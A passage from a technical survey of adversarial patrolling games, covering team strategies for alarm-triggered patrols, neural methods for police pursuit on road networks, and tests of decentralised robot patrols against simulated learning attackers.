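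The search starts with any joint route and changes one patroller's route at a time. It can get stuck if it accepts only changes that immediately improve protection. Suppose patroller 1 can reach A or B, patroller 2 can reach only A, and patroller 1 is going to A. Patroller 2 adds nothing by going there too, and patroller 1 gains nothing by switching to B if both targets matter equally. The search would stop with one target protected instead of two. Basilico and colleagues therefore give some extra credit for reaching a target twice, which sends patroller 2 to A, and patroller 1 then gains by switching to B.

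### From one search to a whole strategy

A guarantee for each search extends to the defender's whole strategy if the intruder's probabilities follow a *no-regret rule*. Under such a rule, the intruder's average gain over many rounds is almost as high as if it had always attacked the best single target. The multiplicative weights rule, for example, starts with equal weights on all targets and, after each round, raises the weights of those that would have yielded more.

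Let V be the value of the game under the best joint strategy, and let α be the fraction of the best joint route's payoff that each search guarantees, here 1 − 1/e. The best joint strategy would give the defender at least V against the intruder's probabilities in any round, so some joint route does too, and the search finds one that gives at least αV. The defender's average payoff over T rounds is therefore at least αV. Because the intruder has almost no regret, this average would not have been much lower if the intruder had attacked any single target in every round.

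The defender can now pick one of the T joint routes at random, each with equal probability. With n targets and the standard bound for multiplicative weights, this guarantees at least

$$\alpha V-\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{2T}}$$

*Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* (2017) proves a general result of this kind for any approximate search. For 120 targets, reducing the error term to 0.01 takes about 24,000 searches.

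An error of 0.01 is small if V is 0.8 but serious if V is 0.02, as it might be when a few patrollers guard many valuable targets. Kawase and Sumita (2018), in *Randomized Strategies for Robust Combinatorial Optimization*, solve this by capping the payoffs so that large ones don't slow the rule down. For problems with this structure, they obtain a fraction as close to 1 − 1/e as desired in polynomial time. A final linear program reduces the mixture to at most n plans.

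Strategy generation with the approximate search gives the same fraction if it runs until the search finds no improvement. This follows from the argument given for the metro. The no-regret rule has an error bound after every round but may need far more searches.

### Independent response and the team-maxmin equilibrium

Patrollers who keep radio silence can agree on probabilities beforehand, but each must draw its own route independently. Their best strategy is the *team-maxmin equilibrium*, a set of probability distributions, one per patroller, that gives the team the highest guaranteed payoff against an opponent who knows all the distributions. If the patrollers can draw their routes jointly, the corresponding solution is the *correlated* team-maxmin equilibrium, which here is the best joint response.

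A team-maxmin equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, so no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Other Nash equilibria can be much worse for the team. In their 2016 study of team-maxmin equilibrium, Basilico and colleagues give an example game in which two teammates and an opponent each have two options. In a simple version, each player chooses heads or tails, and the team wins only if all three match. If the teammates toss fair coins, they win a quarter of the time. If both always choose tails and the opponent chooses heads, they never win, and neither teammate can change that alone.

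In a general team game, the payoff table grows exponentially with the size of the team. The alarm game avoids this because all that matters is whether at least one patroller reaches the target. If $p_i(r)$ is the probability that patroller i takes route r, the program is

$$\text{minimise } v\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi(t)\prod_i\Bigl(1-\sum_{r\in R_i:\,t\in r}p_i(r)\Bigr)\le v\quad\text{for every } t$$

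Each patroller's probabilities must add up to one. The bracket is the chance that patroller i misses t, and v is the most the intruder can expect to gain. The size of the program grows only in proportion to the team, so a team of 15 with 20 routes each has 300 probabilities. As with the two robots on an arbitrary map, the product makes the program non-convex. Basilico and colleagues use a global solver, which keeps the best strategy found so far and an upper bound on what any strategy could achieve. If the solver runs out of time, the defender still knows the most by which another strategy could be better.

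For the five doors, the best independent strategy sends each patroller to each of its two unshared doors with probability 0.390, and to C otherwise. An intruder at any door is then detected with probability 0.390, compared with 0.4 for a joint response. The exact value is (√17 − 1)/8. These equilibria can involve irrational probabilities like this one, which cannot be written exactly as fractions.

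A simpler method improves one team member's strategy at a time. When the others' strategies are fixed, their chances of missing each target are constants, so finding the best strategy for the remaining member is a linear program. Basilico and colleagues tested this on random games with two to four teammates. The method solved games too large for the global solver and, with two teammates, came very close to that solver's results on the smaller ones. Independent play usually reduced the team's payoff by much less than in the worst case. With two teammates and many options each, the joint payoff was on average about 1.15 times the independent one.

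For the alarm game, a single linear program gives an independent strategy worth at least 63 per cent of the best joint one. This is also a new calculation. The program gives each patroller its own route probabilities and counts a target's protection as the sum of the patrollers' chances of reaching it, capped at 1. No joint strategy can beat the program's result, because the chance of at least one visit never exceeds that sum. If the patrollers draw their routes independently with these probabilities, every target keeps at least 63 per cent of the protection the program counts for it, by the same argument as for the harbour. For the five doors, the program's result is 0.4 and the independent draws guarantee 0.36.

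### Separate response

With separate strategies, each patroller solves the one-patroller game for the targets within its own reach and ignores its colleagues. The intruder knows all the resulting strategies. If $c_i(t)$ is the chance that patroller i reaches t in time, the defender's payoff is

$$1-\max_t\ \pi(t)\prod_i\bigl(1-c_i(t)\bigr)$$

At the five doors, each patroller chooses among its three doors with equal probability. Door C has a detection probability of 5/9, but the other four have only 1/3, so the intruder attacks one of those. Like the uncoordinated robots with overlapping areas, both patrollers spend too much time on the shared target.

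### What the tests measured

Basilico and colleagues tested the three schemes on random maps designed, with advice from the Italian National Police, to resemble city districts. They generated 50 maps for each of six sizes, from 20 to 120 targets. Every place was a target, with about three neighbours, a random value, and a penetration time of 3 to 5 steps that was longer on larger maps. The alarm gave the same signal for every target. Each team had the minimum number of patrollers, which rose roughly in proportion to the number of targets and reached about 15. Each method had a time limit of one hour.

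| Scheme | Solved to optimality | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Joint response | up to 60 targets | approximate search above 99 per cent of the optimum |
| Independent response | up to 40 targets | above 99 per cent of the solver's upper bound, and almost equal to joint response |
| Separate response | needs no team optimisation | far below both |

The approximate search did much better than its 63 per cent guarantee. With 80 or more targets, it found much better strategies than the exact search did within the hour. With up to 60 targets, joint response was much faster to compute than independent response, even though it has exponentially more plans to choose from. Strategy generation needs only linear programs and searches for a joint route, while the independent program is non-convex. On larger maps, the joint and independent computations both used the full hour.

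At 100 targets, the independent strategies scored slightly higher than the joint ones because the computation of the joint strategies hadn't finished. An independent strategy is a special case of a joint one, so a defender whose robots have radios could also use the independent strategy.

These ratios are easier to interpret than those for the two robots, where the utility scale was unclear. With no patrollers, the defender would get 1 minus the value of the most valuable target, which for random values averages about 0.05 with 20 targets and less than 0.01 with 120. So almost all of the measured utility comes from the patrollers.

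The small loss from independent play may partly come from using minimum teams. As in the two-robot tests, each patroller in such a team has at least one target that no other patroller can reach, so two patrollers can't waste a visit by both going there. In the five-door example, where each patroller has two doors to itself, independent play loses only 2.4 per cent and separate play loses 17 per cent. When there are three doors and both patrollers can reach all of them, independent play loses 7 per cent. Basilico and colleagues leave larger teams to future work, so it is unclear how far their result extends.

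The tests also provide little evidence about the choice of posts. For each map, a local search tried as many covering placements as it could within the hour, solving a response game for each placement. The number of placements it could try peaked on maps with 60 targets and then fell, because listing the routes took longer on larger maps. The search may therefore have missed better posts, particularly on the largest maps.

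### Several attacks

An intruder with accomplices can use the alarm to draw a patroller away from the real target. De Nittis and Gatti (2018) study this in *Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets*, for one patroller and an alarm that identifies each target exactly. Their motivating case is the November 2015 Paris attacks.

In one example, two targets are four steps apart and each has a penetration time of four. A patroller at one of them can stop two simultaneous attacks, because it can reach the other target in time. If the attacks come one after the other, it can save only one target. The intruder attacks the far target first, and if the patroller leaves to defend it, an accomplice attacks the near one. If the patroller stays, the far target is lost.

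The shortest path to an alarm may also be the wrong one. In another example, the patroller has five steps to reach a target three steps away. It should take a four-step route, from which it can still save a second target if the intruder attacks there next.

De Nittis and Gatti show that the problem is NP-hard when the number of attacks can vary, even if all the attacks are simultaneous. For any fixed number of attacks, they give an algorithm that takes polynomial time in the size of the map. For two attacks on a map of n places, the algorithm takes on the order of n⁵ steps, but the exponent rises quickly as the number of attacks increases.

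The algorithm takes the expected number of attacks as an input, and if that number is off by one in either direction, the defender can lose nearly everything it could have saved. If the number is too high, the patroller may ignore real alarms while it waits for an attack on the most valuable target that never comes. When the number of attacks, k, is unknown, no fixed rule can guarantee more than 1/(k − 1) of what the patroller would save if it knew the attacks in advance. Tossing a coin at each alarm to decide whether to respond does better. On the family of maps De Nittis and Gatti examine, this saves about half of that amount with five attacks, while a fixed rule can guarantee only a quarter.

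Their model has only one patroller. With a team, the intruder would also have many more choices, since there are 280,840 ways to attack three of 120 targets at once. The no-regret rule above needs a separate weight for every choice, so it would quickly become impractical. *Equilibrium Computation and Robust Optimization in Zero Sum Games with Submodular Structure* (2017) gives a method for games where the opponent has exponentially many options, provided a suitable search can find the opponent's best response.

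### Newer results for a team against one opponent

Since finding the team-maxmin equilibrium is NP-hard, a defender might settle for any Nash equilibrium, where no patroller can improve the plan alone. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) completes the classification of how hard such an equilibrium is to find. With one patroller and one intruder, linear programming finds one in polynomial time. With a team against one intruder, the problem is complete for a class called CLS, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it. A 2025 result by the same four researchers shows that this is true even for a team of two, though this hardness result concerns extremely precise solutions. With two independent intruders against two independent patrollers, finding an equilibrium even at moderate precision is as hard as it is in games where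 the players' interests can conflict or coincide in any combination.

Zhang shows that when two agencies value the targets differently and face one intruder, it is NP-hard to find the joint strategy that is best for the team among those from which neither agency gains by deviating.

Researchers have made more progress on correlated strategies, particularly for teams whose members learn different things during the game. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the team with an imaginary coordinator who knows only what all the members know in common. The coordinator gives each member an instruction for every piece of private information that member might have, such as "if you missed the train, stay; otherwise continue". The method keeps track of which situations are still possible and merges histories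 that lead to the same set of situations.

The size of the resulting problem grows exponentially with the amount of information the team members don't share. In a three-player poker game with 98,606 positions and little private information, the method took about 21 seconds, including set-up, while strategy generation took 28 minutes. In a smaller game with more private information, the method ran out of memory, while strategy generation finished in 1.4 seconds.

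Patrollers who all hear the same alarm have no private information, so their main difficulty is the number of possible routes, which this method doesn't reduce. The method would be more useful if each patroller heard only the sensors near its own post, or if some were delayed on the way and couldn't tell the others.

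## Police units on a road network: learning a strategy over joint moves

In the alarm game, each patroller follows one route to the end, but police units chasing a suspect through a city can change course at every junction if a GPS tracker shows them the suspect's location. This gives the defender far more plans than an exact method can handle, so researchers have trained neural networks to choose the moves. The networks work on larger maps, but the defender no longer knows how good its strategy is.

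### The game

Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2021) study a *network security game* on a road map in *Solving Large-Scale Extensive-Form Network Security Games via Neural Fictitious Self-Play*. The intruder starts at one junction and tries to reach any of several exits within T steps. At each step, the intruder and all the police units move simultaneously, each along one road. A unit catches the intruder by being at the same junction at the same time. The game is zero-sum, and the defender gets 1 if the intruder fails to reach an exit in time and 0 otherwise.

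The units see the intruder's whole route so far. The intruder sees only where the units start and learns nothing more during the chase, so it loses nothing by choosing its whole route in advance.

With four roads at every junction, four units have 256 joint moves at each decision and eight have 65,536. A method that stores a value for every joint move needs a separate list for each route the intruder may have taken. After ten steps there are about a million routes, so four units need about 268 million values for each configuration. Xue and colleagues tried a table-based method on a 7 × 7 grid, and it ran out of memory after about 900,000 decision points. Its best strategy guaranteed the defender 0.223, while their own method reached 0.85 on the same grid.

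A neural network with one output per joint move has a similar problem. On a map of 100 junctions, four units have 100⁴ joint destinations, so the network would need 100 million outputs, nearly all for moves that are illegal at any given moment. Numbering the roads at each junction and giving the network outputs for "first road", "second road" and so on takes fewer outputs, but each output then means something different at every junction, and a network built this way learned poorly.

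### CFR-MIX: multiplying the units' regrets

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) applies a no-regret rule, like the one for the alarm game, at every decision point. A move's regret is how much better the player would have done, in total over all rounds so far, by choosing that move instead of following the strategy in use. In the next round, the player chooses only among moves with positive regret, each with probability proportional to its regret.

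Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CFR-MIX*, store regrets for each unit's own moves instead of for joint moves. They require the probability of a joint move $a=(a_1,\dots,a_m)$ to be the product of the units' own probabilities:

$$\sigma(I,a)=\sigma_1(I,a_1)\,\sigma_2(I,a_2)\cdots\sigma_m(I,a_m)$$

Here I stands for everything the team knows at that moment. This *consistency condition* holds if the regrets also multiply:

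$$R(I,a)=R_1(I,a_1)\,R_2(I,a_2)\cdots R_m(I,a_m)$$

Suppose one unit has regrets of 3 and 1 for its two roads, and another has regrets of 1 and 1. Multiplying them gives joint regrets of 3, 3, 1 and 1. Probabilities are proportional to regrets, so the first joint move has probability 3/8, which is the product of the units' own probabilities, 3/4 and 1/2. In CFR-MIX, a neural network estimates each unit's regrets, and a final "mixing layer" multiplies them. With eight units and ten moves each, there are then 80 values to estimate at a decision instead of 100 million.

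The condition rules out some joint strategies, because the units draw their moves independently even though they all see the same chase. For example, two units cannot turn left together half the time and right together the other half. If the intruder is one step from three exits that both units can reach, the guarantee falls from 2/3 to 0.618, as it does with the three doors.

A new calculation limits how much the team can lose over a whole chase when its units choose their plans separately. Any joint strategy is a random choice among complete plans, each telling every unit where to go after any route the intruder takes. If each unit draws its own part of the plan separately, the argument for the harbour agencies applies to every intruder route. A team of $m$ units therefore keeps at least $1-(1-1/m)^m$ of the joint strategy's chance of a catch, which is 68 per cent for four units and 66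 per cent for eight. Each unit can convert its draw into probabilities for single moves, so CFR-MIX could in principle find such a strategy.

CFR-MIX may also lose coordination between units when it averages their strategies. CFR's guarantee applies to the average of the joint strategies from all rounds. If two units both turn left in one round and both turn right in the next, the average joint strategy keeps them together. CFR-MIX averages each unit's moves separately, which sends the units different ways half the time. The defender could avoid this by picking one round at random before the chase and having every unit use its strategy from that round.

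On grid networks, Li and colleagues found that CFR-MIX beat two neural versions of CFR that learn regrets for whole joint moves. CFR-MIX was still improving when time ran out in the tests with the largest team of pursuers. The researchers also tested a card game in which six teammates have up to 13⁶, or about 4.8 million, joint bids, and only CFR-MIX found satisfactory strategies in the time allowed.

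### NSG-NFSP: playing against past opponents

In fictitious play, each side repeatedly chooses a best response to the average of the other side's past moves. In a two-player zero-sum game, these averages approach an equilibrium. Police units under one command count as one player, so the result applies to the team.

NSG-NFSP, the method of Xue and colleagues, replaces both steps with neural networks. One network estimates the value of each joint move against the intruder's recent behaviour. A second learns to imitate the first network's past choices on average, and this average is the defender's final strategy. Both networks take a situation and one joint move as input and return a score for that move, so they need no output for illegal moves. They still have to score every legal joint move at each step.

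The intruder in training is simpler. It records how often each exit has recently led to success, picks an exit, and takes a randomly chosen route to it. This speeds up training because the intruder doesn't spend time on routes that never reach an exit.

Xue and colleagues tested teams of four units. They could not list all the intruder's routes, so they trained another network to attack the finished strategy, usually for 200,000 games. They then measured the defender's payoff over 2,000 more games. The table also shows the payoffs for units that move at random and for NSG-NFSP after its five million training games.

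| Map | Time limit | NSG-NFSP, best stage of training | NSG-NFSP, end of training | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 grid | 70 | 0.177 | 0.057 | 0.073 |
| 15 × 15 grid | 90 | 0.121 | 0.066 | 0.072 |
| 15 × 15 grid | 300 | 0.083 | 0.036 | 0.068 |
| Singapore, 372 junctions | 30 | 0.123 | 0.066 | 0.023 |
| Singapore, 372 junctions | 300 | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.006 |
| Manhattan, 704 junctions | 300 | 0.435 | – | 0.039 |

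Units that always took the shortest path towards the intruder scored zero on every map. IGRS++, an earlier method based on strategy generation, ran out of memory because it has to list the intruder's routes.

Xue and colleagues took their main results from the best of five stages of training. They picked that stage using the same measurements they report, which favours lucky results. On the grid, more training usually made the strategy worse, and the fully trained team did no better than one moving at random. The advantage in Singapore is more convincing because it lasted to the end of training.

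### NSGZero: searching ahead with learned models

*NSGZero* (Xue, An and Yeo, 2022) lets the team look ahead before each move, using three neural networks. One predicts the intruder's next move, one estimates the team's chance of winning from a given situation, and one suggests promising moves for each unit.

The method simulates several possible continuations of the chase. In each simulated situation s, every unit i picks the move a with the highest score

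$$Q_i(s,a)+C\,P_i(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b O_i(s,b)}}{1+O_i(s,a)}$$

$Q_i$ is the average result of the move in earlier simulations, $O_i$ is the number of times the unit has tried it, and $P_i$ is the probability the network suggests for it. The second term favours moves that the unit has rarely tried, and $C$ sets the weight of that term. When a simulation reaches a new situation, the win-chance network estimates the result, and the method updates the averages of the moves that led there. In the real chase, each unit then draws its own move at random, favouring those it tried most often in the simulations. In one test, 15 simulations per decision were enough.

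Each unit has its own averages and counts, so eight units with four roads each need 32 entries per situation instead of 65,536. As in CFR-MIX, the units draw their moves independently. The search also plans against the intruder that the network predicts, which may not be the most damaging one.

On random grids of 7 × 7 and 15 × 15 junctions, with four units and ten exits, Xue and colleagues tried every intruder route and took the one with the lowest payoff for the defender. NSGZero guaranteed about 0.88 on the smaller grid and 0.95 on the larger one after 100,000 training games. NSG-NFSP reached 0.54 and 0.48 after a million. On city maps with a time limit of 30 steps, they could only estimate the worst case, using all the shortest routes and a trained intruder:

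| Map | Units | Exits | NSGZero | NSG-NFSP | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | 3 | 7 | 0.167 | 0.039 | 0.012 |
| Manhattan | 6 | 9 | 0.366 | infeasible | 0.102 |
| Singapore | 4 | 10 | 0.181 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| Singapore | 8 | 14 | 0.414 | infeasible | 0.259 |

NSG-NFSP trained on only 100,000 games here, a fiftieth of the number in its original tests, so the comparison mainly shows that NSGZero learns from fewer games. With eight units, much of the payoff comes from the number of units, since even random moves give a payoff of 0.259.

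### Measuring exploitability

The *exploitability* of a defender's strategy is how far its guarantee falls short of the best possible one. Measuring it requires the intruder's best response and the value of the game. On the small grids, the NSGZero tests found the best response exactly. The value cannot exceed 1, so the exploitability on those grids was at most about 0.12 and 0.05. On the city maps, neither the best response nor the value is known. A trained intruder may miss the best route, so the estimated guarantees are probably too high.

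Zhuang, Li and colleagues (2025) retested the methods in *GraphChase*, a software platform for these games, on small grids with known values. Each game had four units and one intruder. The table includes two methods that train over a growing population of strategies, Pretrained PSRO and Grasper.

| Method | 5 × 5, value 0.5 | 5 × 5, value 1 | 7 × 7, value 0.5 | 7 × 7, value 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
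| Pretrained PSRO | 0.493 | 0.975 | 0.486 | 0.980 |
| Grasper | 0.455 | 0.952 | 0.485 | 0.978 |
| NSGZero | 0.467 | 1.000 | 0.327 | 1.000 |
| NSG-NFSP | 0.442 | 0.846 | 0.436 | 0.637 |
| CFR-MIX | 0.417 | 0.550 | 0.212 | 0.225 |

CFR-MIX's score of 0.225 on the 7 × 7 grid is more likely due to its training than to its product form, which Zhuang and colleagues suggest hurts it by limiting coordination. The game has value 1, so some joint strategy stops every intruder. Such a strategy randomises only over plans that each stop every intruder, so the team could follow any one of them without randomising. A fixed plan always satisfies the product condition, so the product form can't explain the low score. NSGZero scored 1.000 even though its units also draw their moves independently.

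These scores are estimates too. For each exit, Zhuang and colleagues sampled several routes and averaged the defender's payoff over them, then took the lowest average. If the units block nine of ten routes to an exit, the score for that exit is 0.9, even though an intruder who knows the strategy can take the tenth route and always escape. NSG-NFSP and NSGZero likewise train against an intruder that chooses its exit carefully but its route at random.

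Testing a defender only against weak opponents can hide its flaws. Zhuang and colleagues tested a simple rule that sends each police unit to guard a threatened exit, using a map of Mumbai with realistic travel times. The rule caught each of two rule-based intruders in all 1,000 games, but it caught a trained intruder in only 2.9 per cent of games.

On a map of Times Square with 242 junctions, every method tested scored almost zero. The methods may have failed, or the intruder may have been unstoppable from its starting position. The scores don't show which is true unless the value of the game is also known.

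### Which guarantees are lost

An exact method gives the defender a strategy, the payoff it guarantees, and proof that no other strategy guarantees more. Most of the approximate methods in earlier sections lack only the proof. The alarm-game planners, for instance, can still calculate the guaranteed payoff by checking every target. With a learned strategy on a large road map, the defender doesn't know the guaranteed payoff either, because calculating it requires finding the intruder's best route, which is too hard.

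The convergence results for CFR and fictitious play also assume exact regrets or best responses, which neural networks only approximate. Li and colleagues prove a bound that allows for network error, provided that the regrets do multiply. However, the error term does not shrink with more rounds, and it grows in proportion to the number of decision points, so with a million decision points the bound is too loose to be useful.

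*Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), the basis of Pretrained PSRO and Grasper, is a form of strategy generation that gets best responses from a trained network instead of an exact search. As with the metro heuristic, it can miss an improvement, so stopping does not prove that none exists.

### Larger maps and maps never seen in training

The retested methods did not scale well on the GraphChase platform. None had finished training after several days on a 100 × 100 grid with four units and 12 exits, and the program stalled even on a 30 × 30 grid while listing the intruder's routes. Listing them isn't essential, since the 2021 tests of NSG-NFSP included maps with too many routes to list.

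Zhuang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Tree-Based Stochastic Optimization for Solving Large-Scale Urban Network Security Games*, avoid listing the choices of either side. Their game is simpler because the units guard fixed roads and don't move. The network chooses the intruder's route one junction at a time and the team's positions one unit at a time, so each unit's choice can depend on those before it:

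$$\Pr(a_1,\dots,a_m)=\Pr(a_1)\,\Pr(a_2\mid a_1)\cdots\Pr(a_m\mid a_1,\dots,a_{m-1})$$

This form can represent every joint strategy, including the ones that CFR-MIX rules out. For example, to keep two units together, the first picks left or right at random and the second copies it. On graphs of up to 64 junctions, the researchers could calculate exactly how much each side would gain by switching to its best response. The total gain was much smaller than for PSRO. Their method also beat PSRO on a graph of 10,000 junctions, where the intruder has too many routes to list.

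Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Policy Generalization*, also choose the units' moves one at a time, and train a single strategy that works on new maps without retraining. For each junction, the neural network receives the shortest distances to every unit and to the intruder, which have the same meaning on any map. Both sides can see each other throughout. The main version has no exits, and the units win when half of them are next to the intruder.

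Lu and colleagues train the strategy on 152 maps, against a strong opponent for each. With two or three units, they calculate the opponent's optimal moves exactly by working backwards from the positions where the units have won. Two units and an intruder on 500 junctions have 125 million combined positions, and the calculation takes about ten seconds. Six units would have about 8 × 10¹⁸, so they plan for three pairs instead, which no longer guarantees that the opponent is optimal.

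On ten unfamiliar maps, two units caught an intruder with an exactly calculated strategy in 60 to 100 per cent of games, and six units caught one with an approximate strategy in 85 to 100 per cent. The best intruder against perfect play may not be the hardest for an imperfect team to catch, so Lu and colleagues also trained intruders against the two-unit strategy. These did about as well as the calculated one, and the units' lowest success rate against them was 56 per cent. The intruders were hard to train, so a better one may exist.

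Five units guarding eight exits succeeded in about 64 per cent of games on a grid and 65 per cent on the map from the board game Scotland Yard. *Grasper* (2024) generates a starting strategy for each new set of starting positions and then improves it with PSRO. After ten minutes of this training, it matched the transferred strategy on the Scotland Yard map but not on the grid. The starting positions differed slightly because Lu and colleagues could not reproduce Grasper's rules for discarding hopeless and trivial cases.

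These successors have enlarged the maps more than the teams. NSGZero's eight units, from 2022, are still the largest moving team in these tests. Lu and colleagues also assume that both sides see everything. According to *R2PS* (2025), which studies pursuit with limited sight, hidden positions make the problem PSPACE-hard, and the team must distinguish exponentially many situations.

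## Decentralised robot patrols tested against a simulated attacker

The learned strategies for road networks still need one planner to train the whole team. In a *decentralised* patrol, each robot instead follows a local rule, choosing its next destination from its own observations and messages from other robots. There is no central planner, and nobody computes an equilibrium. Researchers evaluate the team in simulation, where an attacker tries to get past the patrol.

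### Idleness

Most of these rules are designed to reduce *idleness*, the time since a robot last visited a place. The usual aim is to minimise either the average idleness over all places or the maximum. Madin, Lawry and Hunt (2023), in *Collective Anomaly Perception During Multi-Robot Patrol*, credit the measure to Machado and colleagues and compare ten patrol algorithms designed to keep idleness low, eight of them decentralised.

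Idleness is easy to measure, and a robot can use it to choose a move without any model of the intruder. Low idleness also gives some protection, because shorter gaps between visits leave fewer openings for an intruder who attacks at random.

A regular patrol gives much less protection against an intruder who watches than against one who attacks at a random time, as a new calculation shows. Suppose a robot visits a door exactly every 100 seconds and an attack takes 60 seconds. The door's average idleness is 50 seconds. An intruder who attacks at a random time succeeds 40 per cent of the time, but one who waits for the robot to leave always succeeds. Now suppose the robot has a 20 per cent chance of visiting every 20 seconds. It visits just as often on average, but the gaps are uneven, so average idleness rises to 90 seconds. Both intruders now succeed 51 per cent of the time, because past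 visits don't help predict the next one. The random patrol therefore stops about half of the attacks by the intruder who watches, despite its much higher average idleness.

A planner who cares only about idleness has no reason to randomise. Mallya, Sinha and Vachhani (2025), in *ε-Optimal Multi-Agent Patrol using Recurrent Strategy*, prove that every patrol has a repeating version whose idleness is at most 1 + ε times as high, for any ε above zero and any number of robots. They first delay the robots slightly so that every departure falls on a multiple of a short time unit. The robots' positions and the places' idleness then have only finitely many combinations, so one must eventually recur. The team can repeat for ever what it did between the two occurrences. If two robots have swapped places by then, each continues along the other's route.

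Mallya and colleagues tested this on six campus maps with 5 to 10 robots. On one map with five robots, a time unit of one second raised the peak average idleness from 949 to 986 seconds, below the proven limit of 1,136. The theorem applies to patrols without an intruder. The repeating version follows a fixed timetable, which an intruder can learn.

The same simulations suggest why robots should share their intentions. In the original patrols, each robot went to the neighbouring place with the highest idleness, regardless of where the others were going. On four of the six maps, average idleness was higher with ten robots than with five, probably because robots that met kept choosing the same destinations.

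### Three local rules

*Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing* includes a simple random rule called RAND. Each robot has a map of the places and routes, and hears where the other robots say they are going. When it reaches a place, it does the following:

1. It lists the neighbouring places.
2. It removes any that another robot has already announced as its destination.
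3. It picks one of the rest at random.
4. It broadcasts its choice and goes there.

If a robot has four neighbouring places and another robot is heading for one of them, an even draw sends it to each of the other three with probability 1/3. The broadcasts coordinate the team slightly, since one robot's choice changes another's options. But the probabilities are not fitted to the targets' values or penetration times, and the rule ignores idleness, so a robot may go straight back to the place it just left while a distant room goes unvisited.

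Most decentralised rules use idleness and leave little or nothing to chance. Kobayashi, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) propose one such rule in *Distributed Algorithm with Emergent Area Partitioning and Base Station's Situation Awareness*. Each robot keeps its own estimate of every place's idleness and the time of its latest information about that place. Robots within radio range exchange their most recent entries, and each keeps whichever is newer. To choose a destination, a robot divides the idleness a place will have on arrival by the travel time. A place 60 seconds away that has waited 300 seconds scores (300 + 60)/60 = 6, and one 300 seconds away that has waited 900 seconds scores (900 + 300)/300 = 4, so the robot prefers the nearer one. Another factor draws it towards the base station when it has news to deliver.

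Patil, Langley and Christensen (2023), in *Scaling up multi-agent patrolling in urban environments*, randomise destinations instead of single steps. Each patroller picks a destination at random using its own probabilities, takes the shortest path there, and picks again. The planner sets these probabilities before the patrol, one patroller at a time, and gives each patroller more weight on places that the earlier ones rarely see. The patrollers don't communicate during the patrol. Because they finish each path before picking again, they avoid the constant turning back that slows RAND.

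### An attacker that learns on the spot

The attacker in *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries* gets one attempt. It succeeds if it stays at a place for 30, 90 or 180 seconds without a robot arriving, and it must finish within 5, 20 or 60 minutes. It sees every robot's position and every place's idleness from the start. It can begin its attack anywhere without first arousing suspicion, like an employee whom the guards trust.

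The attacker makes its predictions with a small neural network that starts with random weights, and so with no information about the map or the patrol rule. For each place, the network receives the recent idleness and measures of how close the robots are and how fast they are approaching. The attacker can train the network without attacking. For example, 90 seconds after any moment, it can tell where a 90-second attack begun at that moment would have succeeded, and it trains the network on those results.

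If the attacker strikes early, it relies on a poorly trained network, but if it waits too long, it may run out of opportunities. It therefore watches for at least half the available time. After that, once its estimated chance of finding an opening in the time left falls below 99.9 per cent, it attacks the first place where the network predicts success.

The researchers compared this attacker with four others. One attacks a random place at a random time, and another attacks the first place that it sees a robot leave. A third knows all the robots' future moves, even random ones, which no real attacker could. The fourth learns from observation. It estimates how likely an attack is to succeed in each state of the patrol and how often that state occurs, then waits for a promising state. This attacker comes from *An Empirical Method for Benchmarking Multi-Robot Patrol Strategies in Adversarial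 Environments* (Ward and Hunt, 2023), and the newer study builds on that paper's method. Ward and Hunt estimate how often simulated attackers beat a patrol, and report that this reveals differences that the usual analysis misses.

The patrols used RAND and three rules that aim for low idleness. In DTAP, robots bid for places in auctions; in ER, they compare each place's expected idleness; and in CBLS, they learn from experience which moves work well. The researchers simulated each rule on three maps with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 robots, and recorded 50 one-hour patrols for each combination. They then played the recordings to the attackers. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

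| | Random attack | Follows a departure | 2023 learner | New learner | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTAP | 42 | 57 | 41 | 64 | 86 |
| ER | 52 | 42 | 50 | 66 | 99 |
| CBLS | 57 | 25 | 58 | 71 | 99 |
| RAND | 60 | 25 | 58 | 74 | 100 |
| 1 robot | 82 | 62 | 81 | 91 | 100 |
| 4 robots | 53 | 36 | 49 | 70 | 97 |
| 12 robots | 25 | 17 | 26 | 44 | 89 |

The new learner did better than every attacker without foresight. Its success rate rose from 60 per cent with a five-minute limit to 76 per cent with a one-hour limit. The 2023 learner did no better than random attacks here, although it had clearly beaten them when it had six hours to learn. Attacking a place just after a robot left often failed because robots frequently turned straight back. The tactic worked better against DTAP's robots, which don't do this.

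RAND did worst against both learners, even though its moves are unpredictable. The researchers explain that it leaves large areas unvisited for long periods with no robot nearby, and the attackers can see this. They conclude that a patrol designed to beat intelligent attackers must give some weight to efficient coverage, even if that makes it more predictable.

The random attacker's results support this explanation. That attacker succeeds against RAND 60 per cent of the time without observing anything, so much of RAND's weakness is poor coverage. Learning raises the attacker's success rate by 14 percentage points against RAND, ER and CBLS. It adds 22 points against DTAP, which has the best coverage but also reveals the most to an attacker who observes it.

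The ranking could change if the attacker had a copy of the robots' program. Against a deterministic rule, the attacker could in principle predict every move and come close to the figure in the last column, which is 99 per cent for ER and CBLS. Against RAND, it would still have to guess the future random draws, whereas the 100 per cent figure assumes it knows them.

The researchers also recorded three wheeled robots patrolling an office with RAND, and cut the recordings into 25 windows of 20 minutes. The new learner succeeded in 92, 84 and 68 per cent of the windows for attacks of 30, 90 and 180 seconds, compared with 80, 72 and 56 per cent for random attacks. Each difference is only three windows out of 25, and the researchers warn against strong conclusions. For 30-second attacks, the attacker that follows a departing robot succeeded every time.

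### Robots that drop out and routes that change

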